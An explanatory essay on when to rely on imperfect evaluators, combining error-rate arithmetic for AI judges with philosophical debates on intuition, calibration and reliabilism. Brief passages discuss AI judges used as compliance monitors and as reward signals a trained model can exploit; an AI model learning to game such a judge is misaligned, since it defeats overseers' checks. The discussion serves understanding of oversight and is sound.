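# Relying on imperfect evaluators: when being better than the alternatives is enough, for human experts and AI judges

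## What are we doing when we rely on an evaluator?

An evaluator is a person, rule or machine that gives a verdict on whether a claim, answer or action is correct or good. Examples include radiologists, journal referees, credit-scoring formulas and, increasingly, AI models. All of them make mistakes. People often choose an evaluator only because it makes fewer mistakes than the alternatives, and it is far from obvious when that is enough reason to act on its verdicts.

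Suppose a mathematician in October 2026 wants to use a theorem from a paper that an AI model wrote. On 6 October, OpenAI put 722 such manuscripts online. By the next day it had withdrawn three of them, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026), because a sign error had broken an argument in one and a construction that the other two needed. Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) reports that about 42% of the main results come with a proof in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step. The theorem she wants has no Lean proof, and checking the proof herself would take months. A colleague in the field has read it quickly and thinks it holds. An AI model she asked to look for errors rejects the central lemma. She can follow the colleague, follow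 the model, or follow neither and leave the theorem out of her own work.

The mathematician is invented, but human experts and AI models have both evaluated the release. Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026) reports that a senior mathematician found one paper so unintelligible that, as a journal editor, he would have rejected it. It also quotes a reply from GPT-5.6 Sol, one of OpenAI's own models, that called a high-profile result "a serious hallucination", though this may refer to a different paper. Neither verdict tells us much about whether the results are correct, because the mathematician's complaint concerns legibility rather than truth, and nobody has published error rates for GPT-5.6 Sol on papers like these.

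We can also follow neither and abstain, which means withholding a verdict or an action. When OpenAI announced later that month that its model had proved the existence of Yang-Mills theory, a mathematical framework that underpins particle physics, it did not release the 1,147-page proof. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* (2026) reports that a committee of five physicists is holding it back until they are "convinced that it is correct". The drawback is that nobody outside can use the proof or find any mistakes in it in the meantime.

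We rely on a verdict when we make plans on the supposition that it is right, an account that Dormandy (2020), in *Introduction*, takes from the philosopher Richard Holton. We can do this while still having doubts. Trust involves more than reliance. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Trust* cites Annette Baier's view that trust can end in betrayal, while mere reliance can end only in disappointment, as when an alarm clock breaks. The mathematician's problem is about reliance, and it could arise with a colleague, a computer program or a coin.

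### What a verdict is worth

To measure how good an evaluator is, we compare its verdicts with ground truth, the set of correct verdicts established independently of that evaluator. If we have ground truth for a sample of cases, we can describe an evaluator that only approves or rejects with two measures. Its sensitivity is the share of correct items that it approves, and its specificity is the share of incorrect items that it rejects. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) applies both measures to AI models that grade other models' answers.

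A cruder measure, baseline accuracy, is the share of an evaluator's verdicts that are true over some range of cases. Philosophers often ask only that this share exceed one half. *The “unreliability” of epistemic intuitions* (2014) describes this standard as being "on balance, right more often than wrong", and treats it as perhaps necessary for trustworthiness but by no means sufficient. Trustworthiness also depends on the evaluator's error profile, meaning which errors it makes, where, in which direction, and whether they recur.

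Ground truth is often hard to obtain. Lee and colleagues use human labels in its place, assuming that the labellers agree or that a fixed procedure settles their disagreements. That seems reasonable when the question is which of two chatbot replies people prefer, since people's preferences are what is being measured. It is less reliable for a proof. In February 2026 OpenAI ran an internal model on ten research-level problems from a challenge called First Proof. *Our First Proof submissions* (OpenAI, 2026) reports that the company at first thought the attempt at problem 2 was likely correct, but concluded the opposite after the official commentary and further analysis by outsiders. If OpenAI's first assessment had been used as the label, an AI judge that correctly rejected the proof would have been marked wrong.

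Even a Lean check, which is about as close to ground truth as mathematics offers, verifies only what somebody has written in Lean. The Hindustan Times article describes how a team under Anders Hansen at Cambridge studied OpenAI's earlier solution to the Navier-Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. The team found that the Lean code does not correspond to the proof in the paper. Hansen thinks the code does capture a solution, but a different one from the paper's.

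Suppose, though, that we know a judge's error rates. It has a sensitivity of 0.90 and a specificity of 0.80, and it evaluates 1,000 answers. The table shows the results for two pools, one in which most answers are correct and one in which most are incorrect.

| Correct answers in the pool | Correct answers approved | Incorrect answers approved | Total approvals | Share of approvals that are correct |
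|---|---|---|---|---|
| 900 | 810 | 20 | 830 | 97.6% |
| 300 | 270 | 140 | 410 | 65.9% |

The judge has the same error rates in both rows, but about one in forty of its approvals is wrong in the first pool, compared with about one in three in the second. This is because the second pool has seven times as many incorrect answers and a third as many correct ones. If only 50 of the 1,000 answers were correct, the judge would approve 235, of which 45, or 19%, would be correct. Statisticians call the figure in the last column the positive predictive value, and the share of correct answers in the pool the base rate.

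Each verdict changes the odds that an answer is correct by a fixed factor, whatever the starting odds. An approval multiplies them by 0.90/0.20, or 4.5, and a rejection divides them by 8. After an approval, odds of 9 to 1 become 40.5 to 1, and odds of 3 to 7 become 13.5 to 7, which match the two percentages in the table. Working out the probability that an answer is correct therefore also requires the starting odds, which have to come from a source other than the judge.

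Rejections, by contrast, are more reliable in the second pool than in the first. In the first pool, the judge rejects 170 answers, 90 of which are correct, so a rejection is wrong more often than it is right. In the second pool, 560 of its 590 rejections are right. The judge's overall accuracy barely reflects these changes, falling only from 89% to 83%. Accuracy can also be misleading. A rule that approved every answer in the first pool without reading any would score 90% and beat the judge, but it would find none of the bad answers.

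This matters for the mathematician. Andrew Sutherland of MIT, quoted in Infobae, expects most of OpenAI's results to be correct or fixable, but expects some to contain errors, possibly serious ones. If nine in ten of the theorems hold (a guess), and her AI model has the error rates in the table, then the theorem would still be slightly more likely true than false, at 53%, after the model rejected it. Her colleague's approval would raise that probability by an amount that depends on how often he approves bad proofs and whether he and the model tend to make the same mistakes.

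The share of answers that a judge approves also depends on the pool. Lee and colleagues express it as a linear function of the share that are actually correct. For this judge, the approved share is 0.70 times the correct share, plus 0.20, so the judge would approve a fifth of the answers in a pool that contained no correct ones.

The table assumes that sensitivity and specificity stay the same when the pool changes, but often they will not. Harder problems probably bring subtler mistakes. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns against measuring a judge's error rates once and then applying them, without separate justification, to every model the judge grades.

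A study of mathematical papers shows that reported error rates alone cannot separate the two effects. Tim Gehrunger, a mathematician at ETH Zurich, describes it in Proofs and Prompts' *AI reviews are the new normal* (2026). He and his colleagues used GPT-6.1 Sol to search for counterexamples to the main theorems of papers posted online. It reported major errors in about 6% of 656 papers from January 2025 to July 2026, but in only two of 137 papers (1.5%) from August and September 2026, when about eight would be expected at the earlier rate. Gehrunger thinks it likely that some authors had already run an AI check and fixed what it found, which would mean a better pool. He also allows that a model may have more trouble finding errors in partly AI-written arguments, which would mean a worse judge.

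### Better than the alternatives, or good enough

An evaluator has comparative reliability when it makes fewer or less harmful errors than the available alternatives. It has absolute reliability when it meets the standard required for a particular use, whatever the alternatives. The physicists with the Yang-Mills proof are applying an absolute standard. They want to be convinced, and telling them that the best available referee had approved the proof would not help.

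The worse of two judges can be good enough for a particular use, and the better one can fall short. A second judge with the same sensitivity as the one in the table, but a specificity of only 0.60, is the worse of the two. If a use requires at least 95% of approved answers to be correct, this worse judge passes in the pool with 900 correct answers, where 95.3% of the answers it approves are correct. In the pool with 300, the better judge fails at 65.9%, even though the worse judge reaches only 49.1%. The ranking of the judges is the same in both pools, so someone who knew only the ranking could not tell whether either was fit for the use.

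Beating chance is a weaker claim than either of these. In *Moral Intuitions, Reliability and Disagreement*, Killoren points out that even if moral intuition is better than a coin toss at picking out right actions, this alone would not justify acting on it. Some other source of moral information might be better still, and where the two conflict we might have to follow that source instead.

Much of the evidence for AI judges is comparative. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023), an early and influential test, found that GPT-4 agreed with human preferences between chatbot answers more than 80% of the time, about as often as humans agreed with one another. That was a good reason to use GPT-4 in place of a paid human rater for the same task. But the result doesn't show whether 80% agreement is enough for other purposes, and a judge that agrees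 with people's preferences isn't necessarily right.

The word "comparative" has a second, unrelated use in this field. It can describe a pairwise verdict, a judgment of which of two items is better. *LLMs-as-Judges* (Li, Dong and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes pairwise verdicts from pointwise verdicts, which score each item alone, and listwise verdicts, which rank a whole set. Zheng and colleagues add to the confusion by calling single scores "absolute". Comparative reliability is how reliable an evaluator is relative to its alternatives, whereas a pairwise verdict is a kind of output that even a very bad evaluator can produce. A pairwise verdict also doesn't establish that either item is correct, since the better of two proofs may still be wrong. Li and colleagues note that an AI judge may give answer A a 5 and answer B a 4, then fail to prefer A when it sees them side by side. It may also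 prefer A to B and B to C without preferring A to C.

### AI judges and where they work

An AI judge is an AI model that evaluates something, usually another AI model's output. Most are large language models (LLMs), which learn to produce text from large amounts of existing text, and researchers call using them this way "LLM-as-a-judge". The judge receives the item and some criteria, sometimes with a reference answer, and returns a score or a label, often with an explanation. *Challenges and Recommendations for LLM-as-a-Judge in Multilingual Settings and for Low-Resource Languages* (2026) distinguishes this from annotation, where an LLM labels text that no model generated. Gehrunger's study falls partly into each category, since some of the papers were partly AI-written.

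AI judges are attractive mainly because human grading is slow and expensive. Older automatic measures of machine translation and summarisation count the words an output shares with a human reference, which is a poor measure of the quality of an open-ended answer.

The most familiar job of AI judges is scoring models so that developers can compare systems or versions. *Meta-Judging with Large Language Models* (2026) also lists training and dataset construction among their uses. In reinforcement learning, the judge's score can serve as a reward. Training then makes high-scoring outputs more likely, so the model can learn the judge's mistakes. *CDRRM* (2026), which proposes a way to write explicit rubrics for reward models, calls the reliability of LLM judges "a critical bottleneck".

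Judges also monitor systems already in use. *Who judges the judges?* (2026) sets out a framework in which judges continuously check a model's outputs for compliance. A low base rate of violations can make most alarms false. If 10 of 1,000 outputs break a rule, the judge from the table will flag 8 of those and 99 harmless ones, so about one alarm in thirteen is real. Whether that is tolerable depends on how much it costs to investigate an alarm and how much harm a missed violation does.

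All of these uses have a harder version, in which the people in charge cannot check the work themselves even with time and money. Scalable oversight refers to methods for supervising AI systems when the evaluator cannot fully check their work. The evaluator may be a human expert, an AI judge, or a person assisted by an AI judge, and may know less about the subject than the system does. The mathematician with her unverified theorem is already close to this position, and the five physicists with their 1,147 pages may be in it.

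## How can a source that is usually right still not be trustworthy?

Philosophers have argued about this question for more than twenty years, mainly over whether to trust their own intuitions. In this debate, an intuition is an immediate judgment about a case, made without applying a theory. Nobody has an answer key for what knowledge or justice is, so philosophers cannot count how often their intuitions are right.

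Boyd and Nagel (2013), in *The Reliability of Epistemic Intuitions*, borrow an example from the fourteenth-century philosopher Peter of Mantua. You see Plato running, mistake him for Socrates, and become confident that Socrates is running. Socrates is in fact running, but in a distant city. Peter expected his audience to feel that you don't know he is running, and he used that feeling against the theory that knowledge is just confident true belief. Epistemologists, who study knowledge, still argue this way. Their best-known examples are Gettier cases, in which someone has good reasons for a true belief but is right only by luck, and so doesn't seem to know.

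The dispute began when some philosophers ran surveys to find out who shared these intuitions. Their approach is called experimental philosophy, and *Experimental Philosophy* (Sytsma, Reuter and Willemsen, 2026) defines it by its use of empirical methods for philosophical purposes. In 2001 Weinberg, Nichols and Stich reported that participants of East Asian heritage were much more likely than Western participants to attribute knowledge in Gettier cases. That result has not held up well. Boyd and Nagel list three later studies that looked for ethnic differences and found none.

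A second kind of result has held up better. In 2008, Swain, Alexander and Weinberg asked people about a man who doesn't know he has a brain implant that gives him precise beliefs about the temperature. People were more willing to say that he knows the temperature if they had just read about someone who trusted a "special feeling" about a coin flip, and less willing if they had just read about a competent chemist. Wright found similar shifts in 2010. The story people read first doesn't affect whether the man knows the temperature, so some of their answers must be wrong.

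Boyd and Nagel think intuitions about knowledge are still reliable. "Know" and "think" are the 8th and 12th most common verbs in English, and telling who knows what helps people to compete, cooperate and choose good informants. All of this pushes our judgments towards accuracy. Variation between groups also doesn't show that a capacity is bad. Women may have slightly better colour vision than men on average, but neither group should conclude that its colour judgments are worthless. This argument seems strongest for everyday cases, where people find out when they have misjudged what someone knows. They don't get that feedback when they judge thought experiments about secret brain implants.

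Joshua Alexander and Jonathan Weinberg replied in *The “unreliability” of epistemic intuitions*. They accept that intuitions are probably right more often than wrong, and say the experiments never put this in doubt. They argue that "unreliable" can mean either that a source has low baseline accuracy or that we should not accept its verdicts. Baseline accuracy is also called truth-conducive reliability. A source has trustworthy reliability for a given purpose when its baseline accuracy and our knowledge of its error profile together license us to accept its verdict for that purpose.

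### A device that is right 51% of the time

In *Experimental Philosophy, Noisy Intuitions, and Messy Inferences*, Weinberg (2016) distinguishes being usually right from being trustworthy by imagining two devices that test whether a sample is an acid or a base. The first is right only 51% of the time. But we can test the same sample as often as we like, the errors are independent across readings, and it is no more likely to mistake an acid for a base than a base for an acid.

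Suppose we take *n* readings of one sample and go with the majority. On average 0.51*n* of them will be correct, which is 0.01*n* more than half. The standard deviation, a measure of how far the count typically strays from its average, is √(*n* × 0.51 × 0.49), or very nearly 0.5√*n*. For large *n* the count roughly follows a normal distribution, the familiar bell curve, and stays above a point 1.645 standard deviations below its average 95% of the time. The majority is therefore right with 95% probability when

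0.01*n* = 1.645 × 0.5√*n*.

This gives √*n* ≈ 82, so we need about 6,800 readings. The majority's accuracy improves slowly, reaching only about 58% after 101 readings and about 74% after 1,001. A device that was right 60% of the time would need only about 65 readings to reach 95%, because the number required is roughly inversely proportional to the square of the margin over one half.

Weinberg applies the Condorcet jury theorem here. If jurors are equally accurate and each is independently more likely to be right than wrong, the probability that the majority is right approaches 1 as the jury grows. So although a single reading from the first device is weak evidence, taking thousands of readings can be as trustworthy as we want.

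We could not have learned this from the 51% figure alone. A different device might read "acid" 61% of the time when the sample is an acid and 59% when it is a base. If half the samples are acids, this device is also right 51% of the time. But over many readings of the same sample, the majority will be "acid" whatever the sample is. Going with the majority would then be right for every acid and wrong for every base, which is 50% accuracy, so using thousands of readings would be slightly less accurate than using one.

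If we know the bias, however, we can correct for it by calling a sample an acid only when more than 60% of its readings are "acid". That takes about 6,500 readings, roughly as many as before. Weinberg therefore doesn't need to assume that the device has no bias, as long as we know what the bias is. The same reasoning shows why Alexander and Weinberg were right to say only that baseline accuracy is "perhaps" necessary. If we know that a device is wrong 60% of the time on a two-way question, we can reverse every reading and be right 60% of the time.

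### A device that is right 95% of the time

Weinberg's second device is far more accurate than the first. Its sensitivity and specificity are both 95%, so it correctly identifies 95 of every 100 acids and 95 of every 100 bases. But it always gives the same result for the same sample. If it misreads a sample once, it will misread that sample every time, so testing again gives us no new information. Asking an AI model the same question again may be more like retesting with this device than with the first.

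We have 15 samples and a hypothesis for each possible combination of acids and bases. For example, one is that all 15 are acids, and another is that only the first four are. There are 2^15, or 32,768, hypotheses, and we start out thinking them equally likely. We test each sample, and the device reads "acid" 15 times. Only one hypothesis, which Weinberg calls H, fits all the readings.

H is more likely to be false than true, even though a very accurate device has confirmed every one of its predictions and contradicted every rival at least once. H is true only if the device made no mistakes. Because every combination was equally likely beforehand, each sample now has a 95% probability of being an acid, independently of the others, so the probability of H is 0.95^15, or about 46%.

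Most of the remaining probability belongs to the hypotheses closest to H. The 15 that disagree with one reading have a combined probability of about 37%, and the 105 that disagree with two have about 13%. The truth is slightly more likely to be among these 120 hypotheses than to be H, although H is at least 19 times as likely as any one of them. The other 32,647 hypotheses share less than 4%, so the device has greatly narrowed the field without establishing which hypothesis is true.

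| Samples | Hypotheses | Probability of the hypothesis that fits every reading |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 95% |
| 4 | 16 | 81% |
| 5 | 32 | 77% |
| 15 | 32,768 | 46% |

Weinberg needs so many samples only because he wants the probability to fall below one half. Philosophers would usually want more confidence than that before accepting a theory. If the bar is 80%, which he thinks is still too low, he says that "merely five rival hypotheses" would keep us below it. But the calculation he has been using calls for five *samples*, which means 32 hypotheses, or H and 31 rivals. Five rivals are enough only if each disagrees with H about just one sample. If there are no other hypotheses, H then has a probability of 19/24, or 79%. Rivals that disagreed with H about several samples would barely lower its probability, so how hard a question is for this device depends on the number of close competitors.

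Weinberg says the device lacks "power of resolution", and he thinks philosophers have the same problem. Their intuitions may be accurate enough for ruling out most theories of knowledge but too error-prone for choosing between the remaining few, which tend to agree about nearly every case.

### Single verdicts and long conjunctions

None of this is a reason to distrust the second device about a single sample. If we only want to know whether the seventh sample is an acid, the reading is 95% likely to be right, however many other samples we test. Across all 15 samples, we should expect 0.75 mistakes. Weinberg concludes that no level of reliability short of practical certainty establishes trustworthiness. His example supports this for theories that have to match every reading, but it gives no reason for concern to someone who needs one answer and can accept a 5% risk of error.

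The example also depends on the starting odds, as the two pools of answers did earlier. H starts out as probable as each of its rivals, but that probability is only 1 in 32,768, and the readings multiply it by about 15,000. A single verdict can also be probably wrong if the starting probability is low enough. If only 1% of samples were acids, an "acid" reading from this device would be right 16% of the time. Weinberg mentions a similar case, an apparently well-run experiment in favour of extrasensory perception, but sets it aside because he wants an example in which nothing counts against the hypothesis in advance.

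Independent errors made repetition useful with the first device, but with the second, the independence of errors on different samples is part of what makes H less probable. If the errors came all at once, say because the device reversed every reading on one day in twenty, H would have a probability of 95%. If no two errors ever occurred together, the probability would be 25%. In all of these cases, the device is right about each sample 95% of the time.

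Philosophical theories usually amount to long conjunctions, because a theory of what knowledge *is* has to fit every case. Weinberg quotes the philosopher Brian Weatherson, who points out that one book on the subject describes dozens of occasions when philosophers rejected an interesting theory because of an intuition about a particular case. If intuitions were 95% accurate with independent errors, and philosophers tested a true theory on 15 cases, there would be a 54% chance of at least one false counterexample. If someone searched through 15 cases to find a counterexample, the other 14 matter too, even though the person reports only one verdict. In *Practices make perfect*, Weinberg and Alexander similarly argue that philosophers' methods are so sensitive to error that even modest instability in intuitions is a serious problem.

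Proofs can have the same structure. Suppose the theorem our mathematician wants to use depends on 15 lemmas, and she has a verdict on each that is 95% likely to be right. If 95% is good enough for her purposes, she could reasonably use any one of the lemmas on its own. But if the errors are independent and she does no further checks, she should give the whole proof about a 46% chance of being correct.

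One solution is to draw a weaker conclusion. The readings that make H only 46% likely make it 96% likely that at least 13 of the 15 samples are acids. Weinberg suggests that philosophers might similarly look for theories that tolerate exceptions, just as "tigers have four legs" remains true despite the occasional three-legged tiger. Perhaps knowledge is justified true belief in that sense. He admits that this could be an unacceptable loss of ambition. It would also make theories harder to test, since a single counterexample would no longer refute them.

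Scientists who fit models to noisy data have ways of dealing with this. Weinberg's example is the Akaike information criterion, which gives each model a score of 2*k* − 2 ln(*L*), where *k* is the number of adjustable parameters and *L* measures how probable the model makes the data. Lower scores are better, so an extra parameter is worth adding only if it multiplies *L* by more than about 2.7. Philosophers who want to add a fourth condition to "justified true belief" face a comparable choice but have no way to calculate *L*. Weinberg hopes experiments will eventually supply the numbers.

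### Errors that we can detect

If the second device had been one of several, we could have checked its readings against the others. Weinberg had already made this kind of checking central in a 2007 paper, *How to Challenge Intuitions Empirically Without Risking Skepticism*. Every source makes mistakes, including our eyes, so he needed an objection to intuitions that would not apply equally to perception. He proposed that a source should be "hopeful". By his definition, which Perrin quotes in *The Failure of Hope as an Epistemic Standard*, a source is more hopeful the better we are at finding and correcting its mistakes.

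Perrin lists the four conditions that Weinberg attaches to hopefulness:

- External corroboration, as when we touch something to check what we see.
- Internal coherence, meaning that results agree across people and over time.
- Detectability of margins, meaning that we can tell when the source is likely to fail, as we can with eyesight in the dark.
- Theoretical illumination, meaning that we have a scientific account of how the source works.

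The two devices suggest that a source's consistency is a poor guide to whether we can trust it. Two readings of the same sample from the first device agree only about half the time, but we can correct its errors almost completely. The second device always agrees with itself, so repeating a test cannot reveal its mistakes. To find them, we need another instrument that makes different mistakes.

Whether we can detect the margins of intuition is more contested. Swain and colleagues complain that we don't know how to check the conditions for an intuition, as we check that the light is on before trusting our eyes. Boyd and Nagel suggest that confidence might serve as a check, because Wright's participants were less confident about the cases on which their answers shifted with the order of the stories. Wright herself warns that this may not be true of professional philosophers, who can be equally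 confident on opposite sides. Nagel's earlier paper, *Intuitions and Experiments* (2011), raises a deeper difficulty. In it, Nagel accepts a psychological model on which the strength of an intuition generally tracks how widely people share it, rather than whether it is correct. Checking our confidence could then expose unstable intuitions but not a mistake that nearly everyone makes. Nagel replies that we still trust our eyes even though everyone is subject to the same visual illusions. That is fair, although we can check a visual illusion independently, for example with a ruler.

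In *Some hope for intuitions* (2010), Thomas Grundmann argues that a source can provide evidence without meeting Weinberg's condition of being hopeful. He also argues that, on some plausible assumptions, intuitions come close to being hopeful if they are reliable. Weinberg's challenge would then reduce to the familiar claim that intuitions are unreliable because they are unstable. Grundmann adds that unstable answers from ordinary people do not show that trained philosophers' answers are unstable, since that depends on how much expertise helps.

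Grundmann seems right on the first point. Using the second device again cannot correct its errors, yet its readings raised the probability of H from almost nothing to 46%, which is evidence by any ordinary standard. But evidence for a claim may be far too weak to justify accepting it, and Weinberg is asking about acceptance. We were also simply told that the device is 95% accurate. In real life, somebody would have had to find that out by comparing its readings with the truth, or with something close to it. If nobody could ever detect a source's errors, it is hard to see how anyone could know its error rate.

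Other critics think hopefulness rules out too much. Brown (2013), in *Intuitions, evidence and hopefulness*, concludes that experimental philosophers have not yet found a sceptical challenge that applies to philosophical intuitions in particular. Perrin goes further, claiming that perception fails three of the four conditions. One of his examples is a colour-blind man who sees a red fire engine as rusty brown and so disagrees with his friend about its colour. This example seems to help Weinberg, because we know about colour blindness and can test for it. Perrin is more persuasive when he points out that we check our senses mostly by using our senses, and that people were right to trust their eyes long before anyone had a theory of vision.

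### The demand for calibration

We calibrate an instrument by testing it on things we already know about. The philosopher Robert Cummins argued in 1998 that nobody can do this for philosophical intuitions. When Galileo reported mountains on the moon, his critics could reasonably ask whether the telescope had produced them, and the proper response was to point it at objects of known size, shape and colour. Cummins thinks intuitions would need a similar test, with answers that don't come from intuition or any other source that itself needs calibrating. Only a complete theory of the subject could supply those answers, and anyone who had such a theory would no longer need intuitions.

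*The Calibration Challenge to Philosophical Intuitions* (Irikefe, 2024) reconstructs the sceptical argument that critics build on this. If we cannot calibrate our intuitions, we cannot rule out that our preconceptions, or effects like the order of the stories, have badly distorted our theories. And if we cannot rule that out, we lack much of the knowledge that philosophers claim to get from thinking about cases.

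Irikefe replies that Cummins sets a standard nothing could meet. We know the sizes and colours of the objects used to test the telescope only through eyesight, which needs calibrating too. An eye test relies on the examiner's eyesight, and if we trace back who tested each examiner, we eventually reach someone whose eyes nobody has tested. Weatherson has suggested that perception is different because we can check one sense against another, whereas intuitions don't divide up so neatly. Irikefe answers that smell and hearing are just as uncalibrated as sight. This answer works against Cummins, who rules out every uncalibrated source, but it doesn't show that checking one sense against another is useless. Two senses that rarely make the same mistake can reveal each other's errors even if nobody has calibrated either of them.

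In 2012, Weinberg and several colleagues proposed a more modest demand, which they call extrapolative calibration. It means testing a source where we can check the answers and extending the result to places where we can't. They think this is possible for intuitions in principle, but that none of the available ways of doing it is fruitful yet. Irikefe thinks philosophers can already meet the demand. In *The Methodological Necessity of Experimental Philosophy*, Weinberg argues that philosophers need some scientific methods to catch their own errors, but he rejects the idea that every appeal to intuition must be certified in advance.

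Extrapolation was a problem even for Galileo. Irikefe quotes the philosopher Edouard Machery, who notes that people calibrated the telescope on towers and other objects on earth, not on the craters of the moon. Martin Horky, one of Galileo's opponents, used this to question whether an instrument that worked on earth would work on the sky. Our mathematician would face the same question if she tested her AI model on proofs she already understands, some with deliberate mistakes. She could count how many mistakes it found, but she would still need a reason to think it does as well on a theorem that nobody has checked.

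## Does justified belief or trust require an absolute level of reliability?

Suppose our mathematician tests her AI model on proofs she already understands, and it judges 80% of them correctly. She must then decide whether 80% is enough to believe its verdict on the new theorem. Philosophers have argued about a general version of this question since 1979, when Alvin Goldman proposed what is now called process reliabilism, the theory that a belief is justified if it comes from a reliable process, meaning one that tends to produce true beliefs. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reliabilist Epistemology* (2008) gives examples of reliable processes (perception, memory and good reasoning) and unreliable ones (wishful thinking, guesswork and hasty generalisation).

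Reliabilists don't give an exact figure for how reliable a way of forming beliefs must be. Goldman's threshold is below 100%, so a justified belief can be false. It is presumably well above 50%, and William Alston, another reliabilist, asked for "considerably more than half". Beddor (2026), in *Reliabilism and its Rivals*, explains that Goldman left the figure vague because the ordinary concept of justification is vague, just as there is no exact price at which something becomes expensive. This is a reasonable defence of the theory as an account of what we mean by "justified", but it is less useful to someone who has to set a pass mark for an AI judge.

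Justification also comes in degrees, and we tend to think a belief is better justified if it comes from a more reliable process. A process that is more reliable than its alternatives can therefore produce better justified beliefs, but that advantage alone doesn't make them justified, just as being taller than your brother doesn't make you tall. If one historian assigns undated letters to the right decade 40% of the time and her rivals manage 30%, she is the best source available, but a reliabilist would still say that we aren't justified in believing her dates.

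Meeting a threshold of reliability may not be enough to justify a belief. In 1980 Laurence BonJour imagined Norman, a perfectly reliable clairvoyant who has no evidence that he has this power or that anyone could. Through clairvoyance, Norman comes to believe that the President is in New York. BonJour thinks this belief is unjustified, even though its source is reliable. Someone who follows a reliable AI judge without any evidence that it is reliable seems to be in much the same position.

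### One verdict, several success rates

To say how reliable a process is, we have to describe it, and we can always do so in many ways. This is called the generality problem. Beddor's example is his belief that there is a dog outside his window. He could say it came from vision, from vision of a dog, or from vision of an animate creature in good light on a Tuesday afternoon. Each description covers a different set of beliefs, and the share that are true may differ between sets. If the description is so narrow that it covers only this one belief, the process is 100% reliable if there is a dog and 0% reliable if there isn't.

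The judge from the opening section, with sensitivity 0.90 and specificity 0.80, shows how much this can matter. Suppose it rejects an answer from the pool in which 900 of 1,000 answers are correct, and we conclude that the answer is wrong. All four descriptions in the table fit what we did.

| How we formed the belief | Share of such beliefs that are true |
|---|---|
| Accepting any verdict, in either pool | 86% |
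| Accepting any verdict, in this pool | 89% |
| Accepting a rejection, in either pool | 84% |
| Accepting a rejection, in this pool | 47% |

The process looks reliable under the first three descriptions, but under the last it is worse than a coin toss. The last is the best for practical purposes because it uses everything we know about the case. It generally makes sense to use the narrowest description for which we have enough data, but narrowing the description can quickly leave us with too little. If the mathematician has 30 test proofs, perhaps only two resemble the one she cares about.

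Comparative reliability has the same problem. Her model may be more accurate than her colleague across all the proofs both have judged, but less accurate on proofs in his field. We can't say which is more reliable until we decide which cases count.

### Knowledge from unreliable abilities

Turri argues in *Unreliable Knowledge* that knowledge doesn't have to come from a reliable source, though most epistemologists think it does. His reason is that knowledge is an achievement, and people often achieve things through unreliable abilities. Ted Williams, whom Turri calls the best hitter in baseball history, failed to get a hit more often than not. Alexander Ovechkin, the top scorer in the National Hockey League from 2005 to 2010, scored on about one in eight shots (269 goals from 2,159), yet many of those goals were achievements. The first two steps of Geno, an eleven-month-old who was not a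 reliable walker, were also achievements. Turri thinks we should expect the same of knowledge unless someone gives us a special reason not to.

One proposed reason for requiring reliability is that knowledge can't be a matter of luck. Turri answers that unreliable performers still have some ability, and succeeding through a weak ability is different from succeeding by luck alone. A harder case is someone who has inside information that a lottery ticket has a 30% chance of winning, believes on this basis that it will win, and turns out to be right. She doesn't seem to have known that it would win. Turri replies that a reliability requirement doesn't handle lottery cases either, since reliabilists generally accept that you don't know your ticket will lose even when the odds are 999,999 to 1. This is a fair point against reliabilists, but it doesn't explain why the woman with the tip lacks knowledge.

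Turri's other argument is about science. We know that space-time is curved because this hypothesis best explains many observations, such as how much the Sun bends light. He thinks inferring the best explanation can give us knowledge even if the method isn't reliable.

Even if Turri is right, this doesn't help much in deciding whom to rely on. We credit Ovechkin with a goal once the puck is in the net, but someone who consults an evaluator has to act before finding out which verdicts were right. If only one in eight is right, she would usually be acting on a wrong one. Turri's argument also doesn't depend on being better than the alternatives. Geno walks worse than almost everyone he knows, but he still gets credit for his steps. The most successful of a hundred people guessing at random does better than the others, but not through any ability.

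### Experts among the ignorant

Goldman first defined an expert in a domain as someone who can help others, especially laypeople, solve problems or carry out tasks that they couldn't manage on their own. He then suggested that experts can do this because they have more true beliefs and fewer false beliefs about the domain than most people do. Neither account depends on reputation, so someone can be an expert without anybody knowing.

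If experts only have to know more than most people, someone who knows very little can qualify when nearly everyone else knows less. Suppose an astronomer discovers a planet in a distant galaxy and has just three beliefs about it, all true, while almost nobody else knows that it exists. She knows more about the planet than most people do, but Goldman doubts that three true beliefs are enough to make her an expert on it. He therefore considers adding an absolute condition, that an expert must have a "very substantial" number of true beliefs, but he doesn't say how many that is.

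This rules out the astronomer, but it doesn't guarantee that an expert's beliefs are probably true. Suppose most people have 1,000 true beliefs and 9,000 false ones about some subject, and one woman has 6,000 true and 7,000 false. She has more true beliefs and fewer false ones than most people, and she has many true beliefs in absolute terms. But 54% of her beliefs are false, so she would fail Alston's test for a reliable source.

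Goldman also suggests a purely absolute definition, with a high threshold for true beliefs and a comparably high one for avoiding errors. She would fail that too, but most native English speakers might count as experts on English by this definition, even though few know much more about the language than their neighbours. Goldman doesn't choose one definition for every purpose, because he thinks people use "expert" differently in different contexts.

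The comparative definition also depends on whom we compare the expert with. Goldman suggests that the best physician of the eighth century was a medical expert for his time, even though he had more false beliefs about medicine than an average doctor has today. A patient who had already decided to see a physician was right to look for this kind of expertise. But a patient deciding whether to see one at all needed to know whether the treatment was better than nothing, which he couldn't learn from how the physician ranked among other physicians.

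### Thresholds and the pursuit of truth

If we want truth, it isn't obvious why we should insist on a threshold of reliability. Ahlstrom-Vij and Dunn (2020), in *Why no true Reliabilist should endorse Reliabilism*, think reliabilists have no good answer. On their account, the natural reason to become a reliabilist is that true belief is good, we should promote it, and justification is valuable only as a means to it. But reliabilists also say we shouldn't hold unjustified beliefs, so they forbid us to form a belief by an unreliable process even if doing so would lead to more true beliefs overall.

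Ahlstrom-Vij and Dunn's main example is climate change. They think it highly likely that most people on both sides believe what fits their political group. This process is unreliable, since different groups believe contradictory things. But science communication research by Dan Kahan and others suggests that we can use it to make climate change deniers' beliefs more accurate, for instance by presenting information in ways that appeal to their values. Ahlstrom-Vij and Dunn say this might be the only practical way to persuade them. A reliabilist who wants people to have more true beliefs should therefore recommend this method of persuasion, while also saying that people shouldn't form beliefs by matching their political group.

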